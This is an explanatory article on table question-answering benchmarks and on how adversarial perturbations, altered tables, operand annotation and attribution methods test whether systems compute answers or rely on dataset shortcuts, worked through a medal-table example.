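# Do table question-answering systems understand questions or exploit dataset statistics? What adversarial tests show

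## Table question answering, its benchmarks, and what "understanding" means in a test

Table question answering is the task of using a given table to answer a question written in ordinary language. The answer may be a name, a number, or sometimes a short list. The task is useful because much of the world's data sits in databases, and most people cannot write SQL, the language used to query them. Researchers track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with known answers. The usual score is answer accuracy, the share of questions whose final answer is correct, however the system reached it.

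That last clause causes the trouble. Take a small table of medals from the benchmark WikiSQL, which Zhu, Zhou and Xia (2020), in *Generating Semantically Valid Adversarial Questions for TableQA*, use as their example:

| Nation | Rank | Gold | Silver | Bronze | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| France | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Hungary | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ukraine | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
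| Bulgaria | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Poland | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Answering the question "Which nation earned the most gold medals?" by computation requires finding the largest number in the Gold column and reading off the nation beside it. The answer is Russia. But Russia is also in the first row, has rank 1, and has the largest total, the most silver and the most bronze. Someone who had never seen the table might also guess Russia from general knowledge of sport. A system that relied on any one of these six cues would be marked correct. Each is a shortcut, a regularity of the dataset that gives the right answer without the computation the question asks for.

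After the best systems had overtaken human scores on WikiSQL, Zhu and colleagues asked whether such systems "really understand natural language questions and reason with given tables" or merely pick up statistical patterns that will fail elsewhere. Even ten thousand correct answers cannot settle that question if the shortcuts work on most of the tables tested.

### Two benchmarks, built in opposite directions

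Pasupat and Liang (2015), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, introduced WikiTableQuestions. They randomly selected Wikipedia tables with at least 8 rows and 5 columns and paid crowdworkers to write trivia questions about them. To get more than simple lookups, they included one of 36 prompts with each request, such as an instruction that the question should require calculation. Other workers then answered the questions. The dataset kept the questions for which at least two workers agreed on the answer, about 69% of the total, leaving 22,033 questions on 2,108 tables. A fifth of the tables, with all their questions, went into the test set, so systems are tested only on tables that were not in the training data.

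The questions are fairly hard. When Pasupat and Liang sorted 200 of them by the operations they need, 13.5% needed only a lookup and about a quarter needed a superlative such as "most" or "first". Others needed counting, arithmetic or a combination of conditions, and 21% fell outside the formal language they had designed for the purpose. The dataset doesn't record the right computation for any question. A system in training gets the question, the table and the answer, and has to find a computation that produces the answer. Many sequences of table operations, called spurious programs, reach the right answer by the wrong computation.

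WikiSQL was built in the opposite order, from query to question. In *Seq2SQL*, Zhong, Xiong and Socher (2017) generated random SQL queries for Wikipedia tables and used templates to turn each query into a stilted question. One crowdworker then reworded the question, and two others checked that its meaning was unchanged. Rewordings too close to the template were discarded. WikiSQL is much larger, with 80,654 questions on 24,241 tables, and much more uniform. Every query selects one column, may apply an aggregate to it (count, sum, average, minimum or maximum), and keeps the rows that meet some conditions. One question about the medal table is "What is the bronze value associated with ranks over 5?" The query selects Bronze where Rank is above 5, and the answer is 1.

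That form cannot express "the nation in the row where Gold is largest". The question used throughout this reference is therefore comparable in difficulty to those in WikiTableQuestions, although its table comes from WikiSQL.

Because WikiSQL stores the queries, it also allows a stricter score, query accuracy, which is the share of questions for which the system writes the correct database query. (The WikiSQL literature usually calls this logical-form accuracy, and calls answer accuracy execution accuracy.) For the bronze question, selecting Total where Rank is above 5 also gives 1, as does counting the rows where Rank is above 5. Both queries are wrong, but answer accuracy counts them as correct. Query accuracy has the opposite fault. As Zhong and colleagues point out, it compares queries as strings of text, so it can count a correct query as wrong because its conditions are in a different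 order. They report both scores for that reason, and the gap between the two is at best a rough hint of how many right answers came from wrong queries.

The robustness tests also use two smaller datasets, SQA and TAT-QA. SQA breaks complex questions from WikiTableQuestions into 6,066 short conversations, averaging 2.9 questions each. Later questions in a conversation depend on earlier ones. TAT-QA pairs financial tables with passages of text, and most of its questions require numerical reasoning.

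These ways of collecting questions did leave shortcuts behind to some degree. In preliminary work for *ROBUT*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) noticed that questions in WikiTableQuestions often draw on the first three or last two rows of the table, presumably because workers wrote about the rows that caught their eye. Questions that need counting usually open with "how many". A system could learn these regularities, but whether a given system did depends partly on what it takes as input.

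### Four families of system

Parsers translate the question into a query, which a database then runs. The best-known example on WikiSQL is SQLova, which Hwang, Yim and colleagues (2019) presented in *A Comprehensive Exploration on WikiSQL with Table-Aware Word Contextualization*. Its input is only the question followed by the column headers, which for the medal table are Rank, Nation, Gold, Silver, Bronze and Total. BERT, a pretrained language model, turns these words into vectors that reflect their context. Six small modules then fill in the slots of the query: which column to select, which aggregate to apply, how many conditions there are, and the column, operator and value of each condition. Neural Programmer (2016), an older system, chose its table operations inside a neural network, and small changes in wording could make it fail.

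This design determines which shortcuts are available. If somebody reverses the rows of the medal table, or gives Poland nine gold medals, SQLova in its basic form writes the same query, because its input doesn't include the cells. Any shortcut it uses must rely on the wording of the question or the headers. Tests that alter the cells cannot expose such a shortcut, so a good result on one would be little evidence that SQLova understands the question.

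A second family picks cells. Google's TAPAS (2020) flattens the table into one sequence of words and feeds it, with the question, to a BERT-style network. *TableFormer* (Yang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) explains that each word also carries labels for its row number, column number and numerical rank. One output layer selects cells and another chooses an operation, such as a count, to apply to them. For the running question, TAPAS should select the cell "Russia" and apply no operation. Because the row number is part of the input, a rule like "prefer the top row" is very easy to learn.

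TAPEX and its successor OmniTab generate the answer directly, word by word. Both use BART, a general sequence-to-sequence language model, with no table-specific parts; OmniTab adds further training on natural and synthetic questions. Neither system produces a query or selects a cell that a reader could inspect, and the answer need not appear in the table.

Another family consists of general language models, which receive the table as text in the prompt. In *TableRoute*, Wang, Gan and Qi (2026) sort current practice into three strategies: letting the model read the full table, cutting the table down to the relevant part first, or having the model write a program and run it. In the third strategy the model again acts as a parser, except that it may have seen the cells. General language models differ from the other families in how much text they were trained on. Both main benchmarks take their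 tables from Wikipedia, which is also standard training material for language models, so these systems may be remembering the answer, which was not a realistic possibility for SQLova.

### Scores, past and present

Zhong and colleagues reported 59.4% answer accuracy on WikiSQL in 2017. Two years later, SQLova reached 89.6%. Hwang and colleagues called this "super-human" because 246 crowdworkers had scored 88.3% on a random sample of 1,551 test questions.

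SQLova's lead over the crowdworkers came from execution-guided decoding, which runs candidate queries against the table and discards those that fail or return nothing. Without it, SQLova scored 86.2%, below the crowdworkers. On the same 1,551 questions, SQLova scored 86.8% without the decoding and 91.0% with it. The crowdworkers were paid to copy values out of cells, and some misread ambiguous wording, for instance by taking "and" between two conditions to mean "or".

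The benchmark's reference queries also contain errors. Hwang and colleagues examined 100 development questions on which SQLova's query differed from the reference. They judged 26 of them impossible to answer correctly from the question and headers. Of the other 74, 49 had a wrong reference query, nearly always in the aggregate. One question asks how many millions of U.S. viewers watched the episode "Buzzkill". The reference query counts the matching rows and returns 1. SQLova returned 13.13, the number in the table, and was marked wrong. A system that mechanically turned every "how many" into a count would have been marked correct. The benchmark therefore sometimes rewards the shortcut and penalizes the correct reading, which makes small differences between high scores hard to interpret.

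Progress on WikiTableQuestions took longer. Pasupat and Liang's system scored 37.1% in 2015, against 12.7% for a baseline that picked a table cell without any logical form. TAPAS reached 48.8%. *MoCA-Agent* (Abdallah, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier results of 59.1% for TAPEX and 62.8% for OmniTab, followed by systems built on large language models, whose scores rise through the seventies to 80.8%. In MoCA-Agent, several copies of one model bet for and against individual claims about the table before writing a program. It scored 81.4% in June 2026, and TableRoute reached 79.7% in November.

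*From Table to Cell* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the highest published score as of late 2026, 94.12%. Its system, TabAlign, uses one model to plan which cells each step should consult and another to carry out the plan. The score comes from a sample of 200 questions, while the full test set has 4,344. (A score on exactly 200 questions would be a multiple of half a point, so the actual number of questions was probably slightly different.) Sampling error is perhaps three points either way, far too little to explain the gap to 81.4%. But in the same comparison, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model without the added components, scores 81.82%. That matches the best elaborate systems elsewhere, which suggests that the sample or the set-up was easier than usual. A fair summary is that the best systems score in the low eighties under ordinary test conditions, and possibly well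 above that. None of them runs on the strongest models now available, so these figures likely understate what is possible.

How the model receives the table also matters a good deal. In *Rethinking Table Pruning in TableQA*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini scored 54.3% when it answered directly from the full tables and 79.4% when a separate trained model first removed the irrelevant rows and columns.

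Wang and colleagues identified the first mistake in each of 200 failures on short tables. In 44%, it was a mismatch of meaning, in which the system matched the question to the wrong column, value or operation. Faulty arithmetic or counting came first in 24%, and failure to find the relevant cells in 17%. So current systems fail most often because they misread the question. This does not show how they reached their correct answers, which could have come from shortcuts.

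### Turning the two explanations into predictions

If a system answers "Russia" because it compared the numbers in the Gold column, rewording the question or reversing the rows should not change its answer, but moving the gold medals to another nation should. If it used one of the shortcuts instead, at least one of these expectations should fail, and which one fails depends on the shortcut. Controlled changes like these are called perturbations. The first two are meaning-preserving changes, which leave the correct answer the same, and the third is an answer-changing edit.

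| Change to the medal example | Correct answer | "Take the first row" | "Take the largest Total" | Recall from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Russia | Russia | Russia | Russia |
| Ask "who came away with the most golds?" | Russia | Russia | Russia | Russia |
| Reverse the order of the rows | Russia | Poland | Russia | Russia |
| Swap the Gold values of Russia and Poland | Poland | Russia | Russia | Russia |

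Oversensitivity means changing the answer when nothing relevant has changed, as the first-row rule does when the rows are reordered. Overstability means keeping the same answer when the question or table has changed in a way that matters, as all three shortcuts do after the swap. Yang and colleagues give a real example of oversensitivity. When TAPAS was shown two songs of lengths 5:02 and 5:00, in that order, and asked for the longest, it chose 5:00. When the first row was moved to the end, it correctly chose 5:02. They interpret this as a bias, learned in training, towards lengths near the end of the table.

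Most published tests use meaning-preserving changes, which are easier to make because the old answer stays valid. These tests miss a lot, as the table shows. A system that recalls "Russia" from memory passes all of them, and so would one that answered "Russia" to every question about medals. A stable answer is evidence of computation only if the system also changes its answer when the correct answer changes. Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2024) included both kinds of change in *FREB-TQA*. Annotators made two altered versions of each table, changing one or two values so that the answer changed in one version and stayed the same in the other.

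The edit must also make the correct computation and the shortcut give different answers. Adding a new top row for a nation with five golds changes the correct answer, but the first-row rule gives the new answer too. An edit can also show that a system uses a shortcut without showing which one. Every entry in the last two columns above is the same, so these four versions of the example cannot distinguish a system that reads the Total column from one that remembers the Games. Distinguishing them would take a further edit, such as raising Poland's total to 9 and changing nothing else. The Total rule would then give Poland, while memory and the correct computation would both still give Russia.

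A system that really does compare the numbers may still make mistakes on a long column or an unusual synonym. Some failures after a perturbation are therefore expected under either explanation, and a drop in accuracy alone does not decide between them. The specific wrong answers are better evidence. If a system uses the first-row rule, its wrong answers after the reversal should mostly be Poland, the new first row, whereas occasional mistakes in comparing the numbers should be spread across different rows.

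These tests measure behaviour. If a system keeps its answer when an edit should not affect it and changes its answer when an edit should, on edits it did not see in training, then its answers depend on the question and the table in the way the question requires. "Understanding" can mean no more than that in a test. A short program that recognised questions of one fixed form and looked up the result would pass on questions of that form, but few people would say that it understood anything. The experiments do not settle whether understanding requires more than the right pattern of behaviour, or what else it would require.

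### Three measures and one worked example

Suppose a system answers 200 questions, first in their original form and then after a meaning-preserving change. It gets 120 right before the change, but then gets 18 of those wrong. Of the 80 it got wrong before, it now gets 8 right.

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 102 | 18 |
| Wrong before | 8 | 72 |

The simplest measure is the accuracy difference, which Zhou and colleagues call exact match difference. Accuracy falls 5 points, from 60% (120 of 200 correct) to 55% (110 of 200). The measure is easy to understand, but it can hide many changed answers because losses and gains cancel. If 30 right answers had become wrong and 30 wrong answers had become right, the difference would have been zero.

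Variation percentage is the share of all questions whose answers switched between right and wrong, in either direction. Here it is (18 + 8) / 200, or 13%. Yang and colleagues, who give the formula, describe it as a lower bound on how many predictions changed. It misses cases where the system swapped one wrong answer for another, which may have happened on any of the 72 questions that were wrong both times. The true share of changed answers in this example could therefore be anything from 13% to 49%.

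Robustness accuracy, the measure that Zhao and colleagues use, is the share of the questions a system originally got right that it still gets right after the adversarial changes. In the example, that is 102 / 120, or 85%. Of the measures, it comes closest to showing whether the original successes were solid. But the denominator depends on the system, so a weak system that correctly answers only 20 easy questions and keeps 19 of them scores 95%, though nobody should prefer it to the one in the example.

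None of the three means much without some estimate of the noise. With 18 switches one way and 8 the other, chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in thirteen, so the 5-point fall on 200 questions is only suggestive. Language models add more noise, since many set-ups draw each answer partly at random. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-3 that way, on 200 sampled questions for each kind of perturbation. Such a model can switch between right and wrong when asked the same question twice, and unless experimenters measure how often that happens, they will attribute all of those switches to the perturbation.

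For answer-changing edits, the score is calculated the same way, but "right after" now means matching the new answer. A system can then score low either because it kept the old answer, which is overstability, or because it moved to some third answer, which looks more like an ordinary mistake. Counting the unchanged answers separately distinguishes the two.

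## Right answers reached by the wrong computation

On the medal table, the correct program for "Which nation earned the most gold medals?" picks the row with the largest Gold value and returns Russia. Three spurious programs also return Russia, by picking the first row, the row with Rank 1, or the row with the largest Total. Their answers can distinguish them from the correct program only when all four are run on a table where the answers differ.

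Shuffling the rows is the easiest way to get such a table. A random shuffle leaves Russia in the top row with probability 1/6, so it exposes the first-row program with probability 5/6. Three independent shuffles all fail to expose it with probability 1/216. Shuffling never exposes the Rank 1 and largest-Total programs, because those values move with Russia's row, so exposing them requires changing the values.

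| Version of the table | First row | Rank 1 | Largest Total | Largest Gold (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Russia | Russia | Russia | Russia |
| Rows shuffled, Ukraine on top | Ukraine | Russia | Russia | Russia |
| Poland's Gold raised to 3 | Russia | Russia | Russia | Poland |
| Ukraine on top, ranks of Russia and Bulgaria swapped, Hungary's Total raised to 9, Poland's Gold raised to 3 | Ukraine | Bulgaria | Hungary | Poland |

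In the last version, each of the four programs gives a different answer, so a single answer from a system rules out three of them.

### Filtering programs with altered tables

Researchers first needed such tables for training, because WikiTableQuestions records only answers and many programs can produce each one. Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, found about 25,000 such programs per question on average, even with a limit on program size. One of their examples is a table of an athlete's results with the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?", to which the answer is Thailand. A correct program finds the rows with a first place and takes the venue of the last one. One spurious program takes the venue with the longest running time. Another subtracts one from the year in the bottom row and looks up the venue for that year.

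Training from answers alone can reinforce such mistakes. Neelakantan, Le and colleagues (2016) trained their system this way in *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer*. For example, the answer to "How many nations won exactly one gold medal?" might be 2, for France and Hungary, but the number 2 might also appear in six cells of the medal table. The training data do not show whether the 2 should come from counting rows or from one of those cells, so the procedure measures the error mainly against whichever possibility is closest to the model's current output. If the model already tends to select a wrong cell, training will tend to make it select that cell more often.

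As a remedy, Pasupat and Liang generated 30 altered tables for each question. They resampled each column separately, kept sorted columns sorted, and made sure that anything the question mentioned still appeared in the table. They then ran the candidate programs on all 30 tables and grouped those that gave the same answer on every table, which produced an average of 1,237 groups per question. Crowdworkers answered the question on five of the tables, and Pasupat and Liang discarded any program that disagreed with those answers.

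The choice of the five tables matters because human answers cost money. A useful table splits the groups into many small sets. If a table splits N groups into sets of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on, the average uncertainty left after a person answers is the sum of n log₂ n over the sets, divided by N. The four medal programs start with 2 bits of uncertainty. The shuffled table splits them into a set of one and a set of three, which leaves about 1.2 bits, while the last table in the example leaves no uncertainty.

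Pasupat and Liang checked the filter on 252 questions for which they had written correct programs by hand. With those programs' answers on the five tables, the filter removed 98.3% of the spurious programs. With crowdworkers' noisier answers on 177 questions, it removed every candidate 11.3% of the time and lost the correct group 9% of the time. Some workers made mistakes, some altered tables were absurd (people died before they were born), and some questions took on a new meaning when the data changed. On the remaining questions, the filter removed 92.1% of the spurious programs.

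That figure still leaves many wrong programs, since 8% of 20,000 is 1,600. The correct group contained about 3,000 programs on average. If that average is comparable with the 25,000, about seven in eight of the programs that reach the right answer are spurious. Systems don't pick programs at random, but a right answer on one table seems to be weak evidence that the program behind it is correct. The filter still helped in training. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues found in *It was the training data pruning too!* (2018) that a later parser scored 43.3% with filtered programs and 36.3% without.

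Mudrakarta and colleagues illustrate spurious programs with the first-row program and nearly the same question as the one used here, about which country won the most gold medals. The filter might not catch this program. The Gold column of the medal table runs from high to low, and if that counts as sorted, every altered table will again have its largest Gold value in the first row. Only a tie for first place could then separate the first-row program from the correct one. Sorted columns stay in order by design, so that "the last row" and "the latest year" count as the same thing in a table of results by year. As a result, the filter can miss reliance on row order, which is the one thing that shuffling tests well.

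*Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (2023) presents a more recent filter that doesn't need human answers. It discards programs whose results differ widely from those of the other candidates. This saves annotation work, but it assumes that the correct programs' results are close to those of the other candidates. If a shortcut can be written in thousands of ways, those versions could outnumber the correct programs and cause the filter to discard them.

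### Running SQL on many databases

Where a benchmark stores a correct query, nobody has to answer the question again on each new table, because the computer can run the stored query instead. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, used this to build a stricter test for Spider, a benchmark of questions about databases with several linked tables. (This is a different Zhong from the lead author of *Seq2SQL*.)

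For each reference query, they first produced an average of 94 near misses, each made by changing a number by one, replacing a column name, changing "greater than" to "at least", or dropping a condition. For the gold-medal question, one near miss would sort by Total instead of Gold. Next they generated 1,000 random databases for each database layout, including values from the query and values just next to those. They kept a database only if the reference query and a near miss returned different results on it, and no database already kept had distinguished the two. This left an average of 42 databases per query. A system's query counts as correct only if it returns the same result as the reference on all of them.

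Zhong, Yu and Klein applied the suite to 21 systems and compared it with the usual check on a single database. The single-database check wrongly accepted queries on 6.5% of the questions on average, and on 9.0% for the worst system. The error rate rose from 3.6% on the easiest questions to 11.0% on the hardest, which should be the best evidence of understanding.

A single database from the random generator would have given the same verdicts on all 21 systems as the full suite, so the number of databases seems to matter less than their contents. Real data contain many coincidences that random data do not. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes an ordinary one, in which a query without the instruction to remove duplicates passed because the test database happened to have none.

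*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025), the current successor to the method, uses a logic solver to search directly for a small database, with at most five rows per table, on which the system's query and the reference query give different results. When ten systems were tested this way on the 1,533 development questions of BIRD, a benchmark of databases from professional fields, their measured accuracy fell by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. The system that had been in first place fell from 71.3% to 58.8%.

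Only part of that drop was luck. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the leading system's disagreements by hand. The system's query was wrong in 26% of them, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference query was at fault in the rest. At that rate, roughly 3 of the 12.5 points the system lost were right answers from wrong queries, give or take 1.5 for the small sample. An audit of BIRD and a newer version of Spider, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), also found widespread annotation errors. Such tests can show that two queries differ, but someone still has to judge which one answers the question.

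### Checking the cells

A different approach keeps the original table and checks which cells a system used. *Adversarial TableQA* (Cho, Amplayo and colleagues, 2018) introduced operand annotation, which marks the cells that should go into the computation. In the paper's baseball example, the answer is 14, the sum of cells containing 5, 2 and 7, and the annotation records where those cells are. Comparing a system's cells with the marked ones would show whether it had reached 14 from the wrong cells. Annotators can mark cells without knowing SQL.

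Cho and colleagues made two datasets. For MLB, baseball experts supplied 21 question templates, which the team expanded into about 36,000 questions on 2,000 tables of player statistics. They also converted WikiSQL into WikiOps, which has 81,000 questions. To get the cells for each question, they removed the aggregate from its query, so that a query for the sum of a column became a query for the cells in the sum. About 58,000 of the WikiOps questions require no aggregate.

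They also built a system, Neural Operator, which learned from the marked cells as well as the answers. At each step it selects a column, a comparison and a value to narrow down the rows, and it finally chooses an operation such as a sum or a maximum. On WikiOps they compared only final answers, and Neural Operator scored 59.5% against Neural Programmer's 52.0%. The scores on the 10,000 MLB test questions are more interesting. SEMPRE in the table is Pasupat and Liang's 2015 parser, and Neural Enquirer is an older neural network that can return only a single cell.

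| System | Right final answer | Correct set of cells | Gap in points | Gap as a share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Enquirer | 13.3% | 8.3% | 5.0 | 38% |
| Neural Programmer | 32.4% | 22.9% | 9.5 | 29% |
| SEMPRE | 64.4% | 58.4% | 6.0 | 9% |
| Neural Operator | 80.3% | 72.3% | 8.0 | 10% |

Each gap is the minimum share of questions answered correctly from the wrong cells. Neural Operator chose the correct cells on 72.3% of the questions. Even if it answered all of those correctly, it answered another 8.0% of the questions correctly from the wrong cells. It must sometimes have chosen the right cells but applied the wrong operation, and each such case adds to the right answers that came from wrong cells. The true figure could be anywhere from 8.0% to 27.7% of the questions, because it chose the wrong cells on 27.7%.

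At least 29% of Neural Programmer's right answers came from a set of cells other than the marked one. Some of this was inevitable because the model has no operation for adding or averaging, so it can only get the sum of several different numbers right by accident. Accidental matches are also more likely in the baseball data because many of the correct answers are 0.

In points, the gap for Cho and colleagues' own system is larger than SEMPRE's and not much smaller than Neural Programmer's, so they are generous in calling it minimal and taking it as a sign of reliability. Their results from training Neural Operator without the marked cells are a better argument for the method. They report that adding the marks raised its score on cell sets by 107.8% and its answer accuracy by 47.1%, relative to training without them. These figures imply that the version without marks got about 35% of the cell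 sets and 55% of the answers right. With that 20-point gap, more than a third of its right answers came from cells other than the marked ones.

Cho and colleagues then tried to measure how much the lucky guesses hurt. In one test they made zeros less common by changing values that didn't affect the correct answers. In another they changed the operation in the question, for example from a maximum to a sum, and updated the answer to match.

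| System | Original accuracy | After changing values | After changing operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMPRE | 64.4% | 62.6% | 64.2% |
| Neural Programmer | 32.4% | 31.2% | 32.0% |
| Neural Operator | 80.3% | 80.1% | 80.1% |

These drops are small. The largest is a relative drop of 3.7%, or 1.2 points, for Neural Programmer after the change of values. (The paper's running text attributes that drop to Neural Operator, but its results table lists it under Neural Programmer.) The change of values affected only 12% of the test questions, so if the scores cover the whole test set, Neural Programmer lost a net 10% of the changed questions and SEMPRE lost 15%. The change of operations affected 70% of the questions but barely changed any of the scores. These are net figures, though, and gains on some questions may have cancelled losses on others. The perturbations are much weaker evidence of spurious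 success than the gap between answers and cells.

### When another route is legitimate

A system can use different cells from the ones an annotator marked and still use a valid method. To answer "How many medals did Russia win?", it can read the 6 under Total or add Russia's gold, silver and bronze medals. If the annotator marked the Total cell, a system that did the addition would get the right answer, but its cells would not match the annotation, even though its method was sound. Similarly, a system can find that three nations won no gold medals by counting either their names or their zeros.

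Cho and colleagues treat a correct count from the wrong column as a lucky guess, which seems too harsh if the system found the right rows. Zhong, Yu and Klein examined about 200,000 queries predicted by eight WikiSQL systems and found that counting another column was the only way a query differed from the reference and was still equivalent to it. Simple questions therefore allow few kinds of harmless difference. Cho and colleagues do not break down their gaps by operation, so the harmless counts can't be subtracted. The gaps are firm minimums for answers from unmarked cells, but only rough indications of how often a system was lucky. The improvement from training on marked cells suggests that many of the unmarked cells were the wrong ones to use, but doesn't prove it, because the marks may have helped mainly on questions that the system had been getting wrong.

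Altered tables deal with part of this problem. Counting names and counting zeros agree on every altered table, so both programs stay in the correct group. Reading Russia's total and adding up its medals can disagree, because resampling the columns separately means the totals no longer match the medal counts. Zhong, Yu and Klein give a similar example from basketball, where a random database may show a team losing with the higher score. A query that uses the higher score to identify the winner would fail there, although it is right about every real game.

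The program "take Rank 1" is a borderline case. The medal table ranks nations by number of golds, so the program will return a nation with the most golds on any table that uses the same rule. A person might well answer the question that way. But the program would fail on a table that ranked nations by total medals, as some newspapers do. So whether it is spurious depends on which tables it has to work for, which an experimenter decides when choosing the edits.

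That excuse does not apply to the largest-Total program. If we give Bulgaria nine bronze medals, correct its total to 10, and swap its rank with Ukraine's, the result is a possible medal table. Russia still has the most golds, but the program answers Bulgaria. Such edits take more work than random ones, but a failure on them is harder to explain away.

### Systems with no program to inspect

Language models that write SQL or code can be tested in the same ways as the older parsers. A model that only states an answer provides no program to run on another table and no selected cell to compare with an annotation. One option is to grade its explanation. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) uses GPT-4o to judge the answer and a short explanation together, because a model can get a yes-or-no question right with reasoning that contradicts the table.

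Step-by-step grades of a model's reasoning are a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Tang, Zhou and Mesgar (2025), in *Exploring Generative Process Reward Modeling for Semi-Structured Data*, hand-labelled 1,916 steps from 300 model solutions and found 550 incorrect steps. They also tested models trained to score such steps, and found that solutions with higher average scores were not reliably more accurate. Steps in table questions depend on each other less than steps in mathematics do. A model can misread a cell that it never uses again, or add true but irrelevant remarks. A wrong step in the explanation therefore doesn't prove that the answer is spurious.

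The nearest modern counterpart to operand annotation is CiteBench, presented in *TraceBack* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026). For about 1,500 examples, it links each phrase of an answer to the cells that support it, including cells used only in intermediate steps. Good labels of this kind are hard to get. Anvekar and colleagues checked samples of existing labels from two older datasets and found errors in 21.7% of the examples from one and 55.3% from the other.

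The TraceBack system starts from the question and a finished answer and looks for the cells that would justify that answer. Given "Russia", it should point to the Gold column even if the model had memorized the result during training and didn't use the table. A written explanation has the same weakness, since a model can guess the answer and then produce a sensible comparison of the numbers.

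## Which words of the question drive the answer

Measuring how much each word of the question contributed to a system's output is more direct than reading the system's explanation. If a system answers "Which nation earned the most gold medals?" by comparing the numbers in the Gold column, "most" and "gold" should contribute a lot and "the" hardly at all.

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) measured which question words drive the answers of three systems, one each for questions about images, passages of text and tables. Their copy of the table system, Neural Programmer, correctly answered 33.5% of the validation questions in WikiTableQuestions. Current systems score far higher, but no later study of tables seems to have tested the role of question words as thoroughly.

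### Four steps and fifteen operations

Neural Programmer reads the question word by word and then takes four steps. At each step it picks one of 15 operations and one column of the table. It starts with every row selected, and most operations change which rows are selected.

| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Reset | Selects every row again |
| Maximum, minimum | Keeps the selected row with the largest or smallest value in the chosen column |
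| First, last | Keeps the top or bottom selected row |
| Previous, next | Moves the whole selection up or down by one row |
| Select | Picks rows where a cell in the chosen column matches a phrase in the question |
| Most frequent entry | Picks rows with the commonest value in the chosen column |
| Four comparisons, such as "at least" | Picks rows whose value in the chosen column passes the comparison |
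| Count | Returns the number of selected rows |
| Print | Returns the chosen column's entries in the selected rows |

Most questions need fewer than four operations, and "reset" fills the spare steps. For "how many games had more than 1,500 in attendance?", the program used "reset" twice, then selected the rows with at least 1,500 in the Attendance column and counted them. Neelakantan and colleagues list this program among those that gave the right answer, although it would also count a game with exactly 1,500 spectators.

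To help the network match questions to tables, the system adds one marker to the question when a phrase matches a table cell and another when a phrase matches a column name. It also gives the network a set of numbers showing which columns had a match. The network then assigns a probability to every operation and every column, and takes the most probable ones.

### Dividing the credit among the words

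Mudrakarta and colleagues used integrated gradients to explain those choices, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly. A gradient alone can mislead when the output has levelled off. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 only because of the input.

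Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from an uninformative input, called the baseline, and moving in a straight line to the real one. It averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the probability of the choice to be explained, x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1 along the line. Each word is represented by a list of numbers, and the word's score is the sum of those numbers' scores. The baseline for Neural Programmer was an empty question made of padding symbols, with the table unchanged and the column-match numbers set to zero.

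The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness.

A toy case with two words shows how it works. Let g and m stand for "gold" and "most", with 0 for absent and 1 for present, and let the probability of choosing "maximum" be

F(g, m) = 0.1 + 0.2m + 0.6gm

The probability is 0.1 for the empty question and 0.9 when both words are present, so the scores for the two words should add up to 0.8. Along the straight line, g and m both equal α. The gradient for "gold" is 0.6α, which averages 0.3. The gradient for "most" is 0.2 + 0.6α, which averages 0.5. These averages are the scores, and they add up to 0.8.

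Deleting the words one at a time gives different numbers. The probability falls by 0.6 without "gold" and by 0.8 without "most". These add up to 1.4 because both drops include the effect that the words have only in combination. The results also depend on the baseline. If it were the one-word question "gold" instead of an empty question, "most" would get the whole 0.8 and "gold" would get nothing.

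Even with a fixed baseline, there is more than one defensible way to divide the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while Shapley-Shubik, an older method from economics, gives each input half. The researchers admit that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective". They defend integrated gradients as the only method of its type with certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the type of method and the path in advance.

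### What happened to "most gold medals"

Mudrakarta and colleagues show the scores for the question "which nation earned the most gold medals". Neural Programmer generated the program `reset, previous, first, print Nation`. On the medal table, this program selects all six nations, moves the selection up one row so that Poland drops out, keeps the first remaining row, and prints "Russia".

The program never compares any medals. The network chose the Gold column at each of the first three steps, but this had no effect because the operations at those steps (reset, previous and first) don't use a column.

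With an empty question, the network's program for the same table was "reset", "previous", "maximum" of Total, "print" Nation. Adding the question changed "maximum" to "first". The scores for that choice follow.

| Input | Contribution to choosing "first" |
|---|---|
| Column-match numbers | +1.96 |
| gold | +0.98 |
| the | −0.09 |
| Marker for a matching column name | −0.10 |
| which | −0.21 |
| medals | −0.23 |
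| earned | −0.28 |
| nation | −0.42 |
| most | −0.62 |
| Sum | +0.99 |

By completeness, the sum of the scores means that the probability of "first" rose from about zero to nearly 1. Mudrakarta and colleagues call "gold" the trigger for "first", and it is the only word with a positive score, but the column-match numbers contributed twice as much, presumably because they also reflected the match with the Gold column. The word "most", which does call for a maximum, counted against "first" but was outweighed. Because such large scores cancel each other, the exact size of any one of them probably doesn't mean much.

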